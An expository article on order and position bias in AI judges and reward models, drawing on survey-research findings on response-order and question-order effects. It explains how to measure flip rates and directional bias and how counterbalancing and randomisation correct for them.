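# Order effects in AI judges and reward models, and how survey methods measure and correct them

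## How AI judges and reward models compare answers

An AI judge is a language model that compares, ranks or scores answers, usually ones that other language models wrote. Developers use AI judges because open-ended tasks have no answer key. No simple program can decide which of two travel blog posts about Hawaii is better, and paying people to read thousands of them is slow and expensive. Developers now use the verdicts in leaderboards, in training data and in the rewards that train new models.

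AI judges often pick a different winner when given the same two answers in the opposite order, a well-documented weakness. An order effect is any change in a judgment caused only by the order of the material. The most familiar kind is position bias, in which a judge favours an answer because of its position. Survey researchers have studied the same problem in human respondents for decades and have designs for measuring and reducing it.

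*A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) defines AI judging broadly, as the use of language models to evaluate objects, actions or decisions against set rules, criteria or preferences. In its formal definition, the evaluation is the model's output when given the material under review combined with a context, typically a prompt template. The definition doesn't specify whether the material goes at the beginning, in the middle or at the end, so someone has to choose, and the choice can affect the model's output.

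### One pairwise judgment

In pairwise judging, the model reads two answers together. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) contains a widely copied prompt for this. The prompt first tells the model to act as an impartial judge, weigh qualities such as helpfulness, accuracy and depth, write a short comparison, and finish with the letter A or B for the better answer, or C for a tie. The user's question follows, then the answers of "Assistant A" and "Assistant B", each between a start line and an end line. The judge then generates its explanation piece by piece, with each piece depending on all the text before it, and a script reads the final letter.

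Which answer is labeled A has nothing to do with its content. The instructions ask the judge to avoid position bias and ignore the order of the answers, but this is not enough. Zheng and colleagues give an example in which GPT-4 compared two answers about business etiquette in Japan, one from GPT-3.5 and one from Vicuna-13B, an open model fine-tuned on conversations. GPT-4 called whichever answer came first more detailed. It cited advice on dress code and language when the GPT-3.5 answer was first, and advice on titles and eye contact when the Vicuna answer was first. The answers did contain the advice it cited, so either explanation would have seemed sensible to someone who read only that one.

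Prompts differ in whether and how they let the judge declare a tie. Gu and colleagues describe versions with two options (pick one answer), three (pick one or declare a tie) and four (pick one, declare a tie with both answers good, or declare a tie with both bad).

### One answer alone, or several together

In pointwise judging, the judge reads one question and one answer and gives a score, often from 1 to 10. Sorting the scores produces a ranking. *Small Reward Models via Backward Inference* (2026) writes this as r(x, y) = LM(x, y), where x is the prompt, y is the answer and LM is the language model. Since the judge scores each answer separately, there is no order in which competing answers are presented.

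In listwise judging, the judge reads several answers in one prompt and ranks them. Two answers can appear in two orders and five can appear in 120, so testing every order soon becomes impractical as the number of answers grows. Pairwise verdicts can also be combined into a ranking of many answers, through votes or a tournament.

Pointwise judging avoids order effects, but side-by-side comparison is still used because it may have other advantages. Gu and colleagues cite evidence that language models agree with people better when they compare answers than when they score them. Zheng and colleagues add that single scores may miss small differences and may shift when the judge model changes. In their data, GPT-4 agreed with human experts 85% of the time with either method, excluding ties, though pointwise scoring produced more ties. Pairwise judging also requires more comparisons as models are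 added, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of models: ten models make 45 pairs per question, and a hundred make 4,950.

### From preferences to a reward

Training a model on human preferences requires a signal for every answer the model produces, far more than people could grade. Developers therefore collect a limited set of comparisons and fit a reward model to them, which then does the grading. The usual link between comparisons and grades is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) sets it out, every answer has a hidden strength p, a positive number, and the chance that A beats B is p_A / (p_A + p_B). Writing each strength as e^r, with r free to take any value, gives

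P(A beats B) = e^(r_A) / (e^(r_A) + e^(r_B)) = sigmoid(r_A − r_B),

where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)). Equal scores give a probability of one half, a gap of 1 gives about 73%, and a gap of 3 about 95%. Only the gap matters: adding ten to every score changes nothing.

To build a scalar reward model, developers take a language model and attach a small layer that converts its internal state at the end of the text into a single number. For each labelled pair they score the chosen answer and the rejected answer separately, and compute the loss

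−log sigmoid(r_chosen − r_rejected).

The loss is about 0.31 if the chosen answer scores one point higher than the other, and about 1.31 if it scores one point lower. In the second case, training adjusts the model to raise the chosen answer's score relative to the other's. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the procedure as logistic regression on reward differences.

A reward model that scores each answer separately cannot have an order effect between candidates. When it computes r_A, its input contains the prompt and answer A but not answer B. Swapping the answers reverses the sign of the gap between their scores, and because sigmoid(−z) = 1 − sigmoid(z), each answer keeps the same probability of winning.

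*From Approximation to Emergence* points out that a reward model's score reflects whatever the labeller was responding to. A labeller may respond to an answer's position. For example, if one answer is better by 1 point but the labeller adds 2 points to whichever answer comes first, the labeller will prefer the worse answer when it comes first.

- If the better answer always comes first, it wins about 95% of the time, and the fitted gap is 3.
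- If it always comes second, it wins only about 27% of the time. The fitted gap is −1, and the reward model ranks the pair the wrong way round.
- If a coin toss decides the order, it wins about 61% of the time, and the fitted gap is about 0.45. The ranking survives, but the difference shrinks by more than half.

A fixed order is dangerous when it depends on which model wrote each answer, for instance when a script always puts the newer model's answer second. If the training labels favor the first answer, the reward model can learn to give lower scores to whatever features distinguish the newer model's answers, even though it is not given the positions.

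A generative reward model is a language model whose written judgment serves as a training reward. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, contrast it with scalar reward models, which they call discriminative. Some generative reward models write critiques, and others derive a score from the probability of a word such as "yes". For order effects, the form of the output matters less than the input. A model that reads both answers together is a pairwise judge and can have position bias directly, while one that reads a single answer at a time has no order to respond to. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) found that RRM-7B scored 75.8 on a benchmark with the answers in one order and 29.6 in the other. *LegalRewardBench* (2026), which tests both generative and discriminative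 models on legal preferences, allows for the difference between them by evaluating each pair in both orders for the generative models and averaging the results.

### Where order can enter

The order of the two answers gets most of the attention, but a judging pipeline contains several other sequences that somebody had to arrange.

- Candidates: the answers themselves, in pairwise and listwise judging.
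- Option labels: the names or letters attached to the answers. "Assistant A" normally comes first, so a liking for the name looks just like a liking for the place. Zheng and colleagues separated them by renaming the assistants. Anthropic's Claude-v1 had favoured the first answer in 75.0% of cases, and after the renaming it did so in 11.2%.
- Rubric levels: the list of possible scores with their descriptions, which may run from 1 to 5 or from 5 to 1. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, argue that choosing a score from such a list is a multiple-choice question, and they found that judges favour scores in particular places on it.
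- Criteria: the qualities a judge scores in one prompt, such as coherence and then relevance. Xu and colleagues found that rearranging these shifts the scores as well.
- The sequence of items: the earlier pairs a labeller has seen. A person who works through twenty comparisons brings some memory of the first nineteen to the last. An AI judge that gets a fresh prompt for every pair does not, but one that receives a batch in a single prompt might.

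Pointwise judging and scalar reward models therefore avoid only some order effects. A pointwise judge's prompt contains no competing answer, but it may well contain a rubric, and the order of the rubric's items could also affect the score.

### What the verdicts are for

Leaderboards are the most visible use of these comparisons. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes AA-Briefcase, a test of office work that makes up 15% of the company's overall index of model ability. For two of the test's three components, analytical quality and presentation, an AI judge drawn from a panel of three compares two submissions and returns a preference or a tie. The company converts the results into Elo ratings, the scale used in chess, with a variant of the Bradley-Terry model that also estimates each judge's quality. If the judges consistently favoured one position, a model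 could rise in the ranking because its work appeared there more often than its rivals' work, or fall because it appeared there less often.

AI judges also write preference labels, which replace human comparisons and can train a scalar reward model as described above. Position bias in the labels can therefore affect the reward model, even though that model scores one answer at a time. Pan and colleagues write that AI feedback makes annotation considerably cheaper but introduces the judge's own biases, including position bias.

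Other systems use the verdict directly as the reward. *Pairwise Preference Reward and Group-Based Diversity Enhancement for Superior Open-Ended Generation* (2026) trains a writing model on pairwise verdicts. It judges each pair in both orders and records a tie when the two verdicts disagree. An error has further effects here than on a leaderboard because it changes the model being trained.

Grading safety takes little more than a different prompt, one that asks which answer is less harmful or more honest. Zheng and colleagues focused on helpfulness and acknowledged that they largely neglected safety, but they expected similar methods to work for safety with a modified prompt. That prompt would still place one answer above the other.

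### How the problem came to light in 2023

Two research groups documented the effect within weeks of each other, just as AI judging was becoming popular. For a deliberately hard test, Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 write two answers to each opening question in MT-bench, their set of 80 two-part conversations. They then asked three AI judges to compare each pair of answers in both orders. GPT-4 gave consistent verdicts in 65.0% of cases, GPT-3.5 in 46.2% and Claude-v1 in 23.8%. Most of the inconsistent verdicts favored the answer shown first. The answers were so alike that people could not always tell them apart, so these figures describe near-ties rather than everyday comparisons.

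The same paper is better known for finding that GPT-4 agreed with human experts 85% of the time, slightly more than the experts agreed with each other (81%). Both findings can be true, partly because the 85% covers only votes with a clear winner, which excludes any pair on which GPT-4 changed its verdict after the swap. With ties included, and inconsistent verdicts counted as ties, agreement was 66%, against 63% between humans. On this evidence, GPT-4 was a good judge of the pairs it could decide, and order strongly influenced its verdicts on the rest.

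Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) showed in *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators* that someone could make a small open model appear to beat ChatGPT just by choosing the order of the answers. They compared Vicuna-13B with ChatGPT on 80 questions, using ChatGPT as the judge. A popular prompt showed the judge both answers, asked it to score each from 1 to 10, and told it to ignore their order. Vicuna won 2.5% of the questions when its answers came first and 82.5% (66 of 80) when they came second.

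GPT-4 did better on the same contest but still changed its verdict on 37 of the 80 questions when the order was swapped. When the opponent was Alpaca-13B, a clearly weaker model, GPT-4 changed its verdict on only 4, and Vicuna's win rate was 92.5% in either order. Position seems to matter less when the answers differ more in quality. Wang and colleagues proposed a calibration method that includes judging every pair in both orders.

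Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 strongly favored the first answer, while Wang and colleagues found that ChatGPT, which ran on a GPT-3.5 model, favored the second. One prompt asked for an explanation and then a letter, and the other asked for two scores and then an explanation. The answers compared also differed, so it is unclear from the papers alone which of these differences mattered. Labeling a model "first-biased" based on one prompt would be risky in any case. Newer judges still differ from one another. On a set of news summaries, *BayesJudge* (2026) estimated almost no position bias for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and a strong bias toward the second position for Claude-Haiku-4.5.

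## What survey research found about the order of questions and answers

For decades, survey experiments on answer order seemed to contradict one another. In some, people favoured the first option on a list, in others the last, and in many the order made no difference. In *Survey Research*, a review of the field, Krosnick (1999) argued that a pattern appears when lists people read are considered separately from lists they hear.

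Surveys have two kinds of order effect. In a response-order effect, the order of the options changes the answer to a single question. For example, some people asked whether unemployment or inflation is the country's most important problem will pick whichever the interviewer names last. In a question-order effect, an earlier question changes the answer to a later one. An AI judge comparing two answers is much like a person choosing between two options, so response-order effects are the closer parallel. Question-order effects matter when a judge scores several criteria or items in one prompt.

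### Earlier questions and later answers

In 1979, survey researchers Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser found a clear question-order effect. They asked Americans whether a married woman who wants no more children should be able to have a legal abortion, and whether abortion should be legal when there is a strong chance of a serious defect in the baby. Support for abortion when the woman wants no more children was 60.7% if that question came first and 48.1% if it came second. Support in the case of a birth defect was 83% to 84% in either order.

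This is a contrast effect, meaning that the later answer moves away from the earlier one. One explanation is that wanting no more children seems a weaker reason next to a birth defect, much as a medium weight feels light after a heavy one. Another explanation, called subtraction, is that people who have just answered about birth defects may take the question about the married woman to cover only the remaining reasons.

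The cause of the effect is still uncertain, because neither explanation fits all the evidence. When Bishop, Oldendick and Tuchfarber asked people to explain their answers about the married woman, nobody mentioned birth defects, which counts against subtraction. Smith reanalyzed Schuman and Presser's data in *Thoughts on the Nature of Context Effects* and found that people who opposed abortion even for a birth defect shifted by 12.8 points, almost as much as those who accepted it (13.1). Opponents had no reason to subtract, although there were only 99 of them. Stark, Silber and colleagues (2018) repeated the experiment in 14 samples from 12 countries in *Generalization of Classic Question Order Effects Across Cultures*. They found a significant drop in 12 of the samples, including those from Denmark, Norway and Sweden, where people accept the two reasons about equally and there should have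 been little to contrast.

In assimilation, the later answer moves toward the earlier one. The best-known example, from 1948, uses two questions that Effortmark's *Book review* of Schuman and Presser's book quotes in full. One asks whether the United States should let in Communist newspaper reporters, and the other asks whether a Communist country like Russia should let in American ones. When the question about Communist reporters came first, 37% of Americans would admit them, compared with 73% when it came second. The usual explanation is that people follow a norm of even-handedness and find it awkward to refuse the other side a right they have just claimed for their own.

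The effect of question order often depends on how a person answered the earlier question, as Smith found in eight of ten experiments. For example, some respondents answered questions about alienation before saying how much confidence they had in major companies. Answering these questions first cut the share with a great deal of confidence from 22.6% to 11.9% among people who agreed that the rich get richer and the poor get poorer, but the share stayed at about 39% among those who disagreed. The least alienated respondents seemed to gain confidence, though there were few of them. When people's answers shift in opposite directions, the totals show only the net change. Smith concluded that order affected individuals considerably more than the overall percentages suggested.

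Large question-order effects are fairly rare. The 1988 General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults, had 358 questions whose context differed between versions of the questionnaire. After adjusting for the sample design, Smith found significant differences on 3.6% of them and judged that only six questions showed real effects. This result and an earlier check of a Detroit survey suggest one unexpected effect for every 40 to 60 questions. Smith thought the true rate was probably higher, because both surveys kept closely related questions together in a fixed order, and those are the questions most likely to affect each other.

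### Satisficing

Response-order effects have a better-developed theory. It borrows Herbert Simon's idea of satisficing, which is that people often settle for an acceptable answer without looking for the best one. Krosnick describes four steps in answering a question well. The respondent works out what the question means, searches memory for relevant information, combines it into a judgment, and picks the option that matches. In weak satisficing, people go through all four steps carelessly. In strong satisficing, they skip the memory search and the judgment, and pick something that looks reasonable. Krosnick attributes response-order effects mainly to weak satisficing.

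The theory predicts more satisficing under three conditions:

- The task is difficult, because the wording is hard, the question demands a lot of memory, the interviewer reads fast or something distracts the respondent.
- The respondent has less ability to answer, for lack of practice at complex thinking or of a ready-made opinion on the topic.
- The respondent has little motivation, because the topic seems unimportant, the survey seems useless or fatigue has set in.

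To explain why one end of a list benefits, the theory also assumes a confirmatory bias, meaning that people who consider an option tend to look for reasons to choose it. Survey options are usually sensible, so people easily find a reason or two, which gives an advantage to the option they think about most.

When people read a list, they normally start at the top. By the time they reach the later options, they may be tired or still thinking about the earlier ones, or they may have already found an acceptable answer. They therefore tend to choose earlier options, an effect called primacy. When an interviewer reads the list aloud, each new option interrupts the respondent's thinking about the previous one. Only the last option is followed by a pause, and it is still fresh in memory when the respondent answers. This mostly produces recency, a tendency to choose later options, though a few people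 may go back over the list from the beginning.

The experiments in Krosnick's review fit this well. Every order effect found with written lists of unordered options was a primacy effect, and nearly all of those found with spoken lists were recency effects. However, *The Effect of the Question on Survey Responses* (Kalton and Schuman, 1982) describes four simple spoken questions on which the first option did about 2 points better. The evidence on motivation is also mixed. A 1927 experiment found larger order effects as people tired, but a 1988 study did not find larger effects among people who cared less about the topic or were less certain of their opinions.

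### A written list in the General Social Survey

Jon Krosnick and Duane Alwin tested the prediction about written lists in 1987, using a split ballot from the 1984 General Social Survey. Interviewers handed people a card listing 13 qualities and asked which three were the most desirable for a child to have. Two-thirds of the respondents saw the standard order and one-third saw it reversed. The percentages below are the shares of respondents who chose each quality as one of their three.

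| Quality | Place, standard order | Chosen | Place, reversed order | Chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good manners | 1st | 26.4% | 13th | 10.1% |
| Honesty | 3rd | 65.7% | 11th | 48.4% |
| Good judgment | 5th | 38.6% | 9th | 40.8% |
| Consideration for others | 11th | 24.9% | 3rd | 39.5% |
| Being a good student | 13th | 6.5% | 1st | 16.4% |

Honesty was the most popular choice in both orders, but good manners fell from fifth place to eleventh. When interviewers then asked for the three *least* important qualities, order made almost no difference. Krosnick and Alwin thought this was because people already knew the list and had three fewer items to consider.

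People with less education and smaller vocabularies showed the strongest primacy effect. All six qualities at the ends of the list shifted significantly among respondents with no college education and low vocabulary scores, but only one did among those with some college and high scores. Different sample sizes explain part of this contrast, but for four of the six qualities the shift was also much larger in the less educated group. Assignment to the two orders was not perfectly random, and the people who got the standard order were somewhat better educated. Krosnick and Alwin argued that this probably made the effect look smaller than it was.

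Sociologists use this list to place people on a single dimension, from valuing conformity (obedience, good manners) to valuing self-direction (judgment, curiosity). That dimension hardly changed, because each quality was related to it about equally strongly in both orders. The extra choices a quality gained from being near the top of the card therefore had little to do with people's underlying values. The dimension's correlation with income was less stable, at −0.27 in the standard order and −0.46 in the reversed one, a difference just short of statistical significance. Survey analysts often assume that changing a question's form may change the percentage of people who choose each answer but not the relationships between variables. Kalton and Schuman call this a reasonable approximation in many cases but advise against relying on it uncritically.

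### Two options over the telephone

*Response Order Effects in Dichotomous Categorical Questions Presented Orally* (Holbrook, Krosnick and colleagues, 2007) is the largest test of spoken questions. It covers 548 experiments from Gallup telephone surveys between 1995 and 2000. Each question had two options, such as "trustworthy" or "dangerous" for a question about President Clinton. About half of the respondents, chosen at random, heard the options in one order, and the rest heard the reverse. The effect was the percentage who chose an option when it came last, minus the percentage who chose it when it came first.

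On average, an option gained 2.19 points by coming last. Recency was significant in 19.2% of the experiments and primacy in 1.8%, which is no more than chance would produce. Order may still have had an influence in the remaining 79%, because most experiments with the average sample of 853 respondents would miss an average effect. When the question is evenly divided, the two halves of such a sample must differ by nearly 7 points to reach significance at the 5% level.

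Several features of the questions made recency stronger:

- Hard questions, with more sentences, longer sentences and longer words, had larger effects.
- Options in the form of full sentences added about 1.9 points compared with single words.
- Options that were not simple opposites ("trustworthy or dangerous", as against "friendly or not friendly") had slightly larger effects, though this result was only marginally significant.
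- Questions late in the interview had larger effects, by about 1 point for every 30 or so earlier questions. Among the 285 experiments with 20 or fewer earlier questions, there was no such relationship.

Recency also depended on how the question was phrased. It was strongest when the wording made clear that options would follow, as in "Which of the following...". It was about 1.5 points weaker when the question sounded complete before the options arrived, as in "How do you feel about President Bill Clinton?" followed by the choices. Holbrook and colleagues suggest that some people form an answer during the short pause and then take the first option that matches it. They warn that weaker recency might not mean better answers, because some people may have favoured the first option while others favoured the last, cancelling each other out.

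The recency effect averaged 2.89 points among people who had not finished high school, 2.62 among high school graduates who had not attended college, and only 0.57 among people with at least some college. Difficult wording strongly increased the effect in the two less educated groups but barely changed it in the third. This is good evidence for satisficing theory, which predicts that difficulty should matter more for people less able to cope with it. Still, all the question features together explained only 17% of the variation between experiments, so they poorly predict the effect on any one question.

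### Plausibility and neighbouring options

Schwarz and Hippler (1990), in *Response Alternatives*, agree that people think hardest about the first options they read and the last ones they hear, but add that extra thought can hurt an option. A liberal proposal at the top of a written list gives liberals time to think of reasons for it and conservatives time to think of reasons against it. Liberals would then choose it more often than if it came late, and conservatives less often. The two effects could cancel in the whole sample, leaving no visible order effect. Schwarz and Hippler base this on reanalyses of old German surveys, and they say the idea still needs testing in controlled experiments.

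They also doubt that forgetting is the main cause of response-order effects. A printed card stays in view until the respondent answers, and order effects appear even with two options, which few people would forget. Forgetting should also make respondents favour the end of a list, yet they usually favour the start of long written lists.

An option's neighbours can affect how people judge it, as can its place in the list. In a German experiment from 1970, people were more likely to call noodles and potatoes typically German when rice came before them on the list. The contrast with rice would be the cause, but someone comparing two orders of that list might mistake it for a primacy or recency effect.

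By contrast, on a rating scale, such as one that runs from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree", people tend to favor the options at the start whether they read or hear them. *The Impact of Scale Direction on Data Quality* cites studies that found this primacy effect in telephone, face-to-face, web and paper surveys.

### Four survey designs

In a split ballot, randomly chosen halves of the sample get different versions of a question. The difference between the halves' answers estimates the average effect of order on the sample. It doesn't show which individuals would have changed their answers, since each person gets only one version. It doesn't show which version is better, either. Kalton and Schuman point out that split ballots test whether answers are consistent, not whether they are valid, and opinions usually have no outside record to check them against.

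Full randomisation gives each respondent a newly shuffled list. The 13 qualities on the survey card have more than six billion possible orders, so no survey could try them all, but every quality has the same chance of appearing in every place. This lets researchers estimate the average advantage of each place and compare the qualities without systematically favouring the ones at the top. Krosnick and Alwin noted that the order each person saw still distorts that person's answer. With randomisation, this distortion becomes random error in the individual answers instead of a bias in the totals.

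Random ordering had the same limit in a long questionnaire. Berenbon, McHugh and Anyidoho (2024), in *Bias in job analysis survey ratings attributed to order effects*, studied a survey in which people rated the tasks that make up a job, with blocks of tasks in random order. Tasks that came later got lower average ratings. The random order spread this drop across different tasks but did not prevent it.

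Rotation keeps the sequence but changes the starting point. Four options give four versions:

ABCD, BCDA, CDAB, DABC

Rotation puts each option in every position once, and its four versions are far easier to manage than all 24 possible orders. But it hardly changes which options are next to each other. B comes directly after A in three of the four versions, so if A makes B look better, as rice did for noodles, most of that advantage remains.

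Until 1988, the General Social Survey rotated sets of questions across years, so a question could have different neighbours from one year to the next. A change in context could then be mistaken for a change in public opinion. In 1988 the survey switched to split ballots within each year, so researchers could compare different contexts at the same time.

Counterbalancing means arranging the orders so that every item appears equally often in every place. Rotation is the simplest way to do this. A stricter arrangement balances the neighbours as well:

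ABDC, BCAD, CDBA, DACB

In the stricter set of orders, each option also comes directly after every other option exactly once. Researchers can estimate the effects of position from either set, but only the stricter one spreads the influence of immediate neighbours evenly. With two options, the only orders are AB and BA, so the four designs differ mainly in whether each order is used exactly half the time.

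Holbrook and colleagues advise survey organisations to vary the order of options routinely, which most still did not do in 2007. The advice is sound, but an average over balanced orders can differ from the result without an order effect. Suppose that 20% of people choose whichever option comes last, and that the other 80% prefer A to B by 70 to 30. Option A gets 76% when it comes last and 56% when it comes first, so its average is 66%, rather than the 70% it would get without an order effect. In a group where 40% choose whatever comes last, the same preferences give an average of 62%. Balancing removes the advantage of either position, but it pulls the result toward an even split, more strongly in groups that satisfice more, so two groups with the same opinions can get different results.

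An average is even harder to interpret when an earlier question changes what a later one means. The midpoint of Schuman and Presser's two abortion results is 54.4%. If respondents who were asked about birth defects first understood the later question differently, that figure combines answers to two different questions.

A researcher can find out whose answers depend on order only by asking the same people twice, once in each order. This is harder in a survey than with an AI judge because people may remember their first answer and repeat it.

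## How to measure an order effect in a judge

To measure an order effect, researchers can have an AI judge compare each pair of answers twice, once in each order. The flip rate (F) is the share of pairs whose winner changes when the answers swap places. The directional effect (D) measures how far the judge leans toward one position overall. It is the share of pairs where whichever answer is shown first wins both times, minus the share where whichever is shown second does.

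### A hundred pairs, judged in both orders

Suppose a judge compares answers from model A and model B to 100 questions and has to pick a winner each time. It judges every pair in both orders, which makes 200 verdicts.

| Result over the two orders | Pairs | A's wins when A is first | A's wins when A is second |
|---|---|---|---|
| A wins both | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| B wins both | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| The first place wins both | 30 | 30 | 0 |
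| The second place wins both | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Total | 100 | 70 | 50 |

The winner changes in 40 pairs, so F is 40%. D is 30% minus 10%, or 20 percentage points in favour of the first position.

These verdicts support four different win rates for model A. Its win rate is 70% if its answers always come first, 50% if they always come second, and 60% if the researcher averages the two orders. If the researcher drops the flipped pairs, A wins 40 of the remaining 60, or 67%.

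D has a simple link to the first-pick rate, which is the share of all verdicts that go to the first place. Each of the 60 pairs with a stable winner gives the first place exactly one win, because the winner comes first in one order and second in the other. The 30 pairs where the first place wins both orders give it two wins each, and the last 10 give it none. That makes 120 wins in 200 verdicts, or 60%. In general, let P be the share of pairs where the first place wins both orders and R the share where the second place does. The stable share is then 1 − P − R, and

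first-pick rate = (1 − P − R + 2P) / 2 = (1 + P − R) / 2 = 0.5 + D/2.

The formula works only when both orders appear equally often. If A's answers always came first, the first place would win 70% of the verdicts, and the formula would give a D of 40 points, twice the true figure. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026), a study of multiple-choice questions, proves that stable items are guaranteed to cancel out only if every option appears equally often in every place. It also splits the bias toward certain places into two factors, the flip rate and how unevenly the flips favour each place. In the example, the flip rate is 0.40, and 75% of the flips favour the first place and 25% the second, so D is 0.40 × (0.75 − 0.25) = 0.20.

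Two judges can therefore have the same F and very different D. *Prompt Template Positional Bias Testing*, part of the documentation for the text-comparison R package pairwiseLLM, contains an example. With one of its prompts, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 each picked the same winner in both orders for 83.7% of pairs of writing samples, so F was 16.3% for both. But GPT-4o chose the first text in 41.8% of its verdicts and DeepSeek-R1 in 57.6%. By the formula above, D was about −16 points for GPT-4o and +15 for DeepSeek-R1. Almost all of GPT-4o's flips favoured the second text, while almost all of DeepSeek-R1's favoured the first.

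A single model's lean can also change with the question. In *JEV versus LLMs*, Denney and DiGiuseppe (2026) tested JEV, a commercial model that returns probabilities over a fixed set of answers, on pairs of survey responses. F was 8.8% for responses about interest rates and 8.5% for responses about the debt ceiling. JEV leaned toward the second response by 0.036 (on a probability scale from 0 to 1) in the interest-rate study, but hardly leaned in the debt-ceiling study (0.003).

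F also depends on how close the pairs are. In the interest-rate study, the winner changed in 11.5% of the pairs where JEV gave its choice a probability between 0.50 and 0.70, and in none of the 12,103 pairs where the probability was above 0.95. The same judge will have a higher F on a test set with more close pairs, so flip rates from different test sets are hard to compare.

### What a split ballot can estimate

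In a split ballot, the judge sees each pair only once. The researcher shows a random half of the pairs with A first and the other half with B first. In the example, A would win about 70% of the first group and 50% of the second. The difference is D, because pairs that A wins in both orders add the same amount to both percentages: (40 + 30) − (40 + 10) = 20.

The same two percentages say very little about F. Here are two other judges for which A wins 70% when first and 50% when second:

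- A wins both orders in 50 pairs, B in 30 and the first place in 20. F is 20%.
- A wins both orders in 20 pairs, the first place in 50 and the second place in 30. F is 80%.

A split ballot can't distinguish between these judges. Survey results have the same limitation. Holbrook and colleagues measured a recency effect, which is a D with its sign reversed, but F is unknown.

Survey researchers mostly accept this gap because asking people twice creates a different problem. Clifford, Sheagley and Piston (2021) say in *Increasing Precision without Altering Treatment Effects* that measuring the outcome once per person is the most common design in political science. Repeated measurement should give more precise estimates, but researchers rarely use it because they fear it will change the results. Memory is the obvious worry for order effects, since people can often reproduce an answer they gave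 20 minutes earlier. If everyone did so, F would be zero no matter how strongly order had influenced the first answer.

The damage may be modest in practice. *New Evidence and Design Considerations for Repeated Measure Experiments in Survey Research* tests both designs on six classic political science experiments, with 13,163 American adults. Repeated measurement consistently shrank the effects, but only slightly on average. Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Analyzing Within-Subject Experiments*, show that pooling the two rounds of questions gives a correct estimate only if the first round's influence on the second is the same, on average, for both sequences. Randomising which version comes first doesn't guarantee that.

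A language model has no memory of an earlier call unless someone includes that call in the new prompt. A researcher can therefore use a judge as its own control by sending it the same items in one order, then in the other order in a fresh context.

Each judgment needs a fresh context because a judge's earlier verdicts can influence later ones. Li and Ding (2026), in *Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges*, had three judges accept or reject 30 research proposals one after another in a shared context, and repeated this 200 times with the proposals in random order. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 73.0% of proposals that followed a rejection and 66.6% of those that followed an acceptance. GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 showed the same tendency, and Claude was influenced by its verdicts up to three proposals earlier. A judge that saw both orders of a pair in one conversation could similarly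 carry over its first verdict.

It may be possible to predict flips from a single call. Shaik, Villuri and Doboli (2026), in *Will the Judge Flip?*, recorded the internal activations of four small open models just before each verdict and used them to train a simple classifier to predict whether the verdict would change after a swap. Given one pair that flipped and one that didn't, the classifier gave the flipped pair the higher risk 62% to 85% of the time, depending on the judge. The classifier can't be used with closed models because it needs access to the model's internals, and training it requires verdicts in both orders. Shaik and colleagues still recommend judging a sample of pairs in both orders in any new setting.

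### Separating order from randomness

A verdict can also change by chance. Language models normally draw each word at random from a probability distribution. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is, and at temperature 0 the model picks the most likely word every time.

A judge that picks A in 80% of calls, whichever answer comes first, has no order effect. Its two verdicts on a pair will still disagree with probability 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 32%, so F is 32% by chance alone. D is zero on average, because these flips favour each place equally often.

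The way to separate the two is to repeat the same order and count how often the verdict changes anyway. For this judge the answer is also 32%, so swapping adds nothing. More generally, let p be the chance that A wins when it comes first and q the chance that it wins when it comes second. Then, for a single pair:

- Two calls in opposite orders disagree with probability p(1 − q) + q(1 − p).
- Two calls in the same order disagree with probability 2p(1 − p) when A is first and 2q(1 − q) when A is second, which averages to p(1 − p) + q(1 − q).
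- The first figure minus that average is (p − q)².

The excess looks small because it is the square of the shift in win probability. If A wins 90% of the time when first and 70% when second, order shifts its chances by 20 points. But the verdict changes in 34% of swaps and 30% of repeats, a difference of only 4 points. F can therefore be only slightly above the baseline even when the order effect is considerable. The repeats should also cover both orders. In this example, the verdict changes in 18% of repeats with A first and 42% with A second, so either figure alone would be a poor baseline.

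Chance has almost no effect on some judges' verdicts. Shaik and colleagues ran their four open models on their own hardware and always took the most likely next token. Repeating the same order changed none of 100 verdicts for any judge, while swapping the answers changed between 19 and 47. Denney and DiGiuseppe sent JEV 493 comparisons a second time in the same order and got the same winner in 98.6% of them, so chance explains only a small part of its 8.8% flip rate.

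Other models are noisier. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs Positionally Consistent Ordinal Classifiers?*, had ten leading models label the sentiment of 200 sentences from film reviews on a five-point scale, which ran from "very negative" to "very positive" in one version and the opposite way in the other. At a temperature of 0.7, repeating the same prompt changed between 0% and 16% of the labels, and reversing the scale changed between 9.5% and 21%. The difference was statistically significant for six of the ten models. This task has no competing answers to swap, but repeating the prompt provides a baseline in the same way.

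In the same study, all ten models showed changes in a run at temperature 0. The researchers attributed every change to order because they assumed that a model at temperature 0 always gives the same output. That assumption is risky for models that companies run on their own servers. The pairwiseLLM documentation warns that temperature 0 does not guarantee repeatable output, so a baseline would have been useful there as well.

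### *The Coin Flip Judge?*

Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, repeated each comparison far more often than most studies do. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini each judged 29 pairs of answers 50 times, at a temperature of 1. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts on a pair differed from the most common verdict for that pair. Most pairs were much steadier, with medians of 4% and 6% for the two judges. But each judge had eight pairs above 20%, and one pair reached 56%, which is possible because the judge could also declare a tie.

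A single verdict matched the majority of all 50 verdicts in 86.6% of cases. A majority vote needed 11 verdicts on average to reach 95%, and for the least stable pairs 50 were not enough. Rewording the prompt without changing its meaning altered the majority verdict in 5 of 20 tests.

Yagubyan's 13.6% "flip rate" is not F. A judge that picks A 80% of the time scores 20% on Yagubyan's measure, although two of its verdicts disagree 32% of the time. Yagubyan also shuffled the order of the answers from trial to trial, so the figure combines random variation with order effects. A judge that always picked the first answer would score close to 50%, even though its choices involved no randomness.

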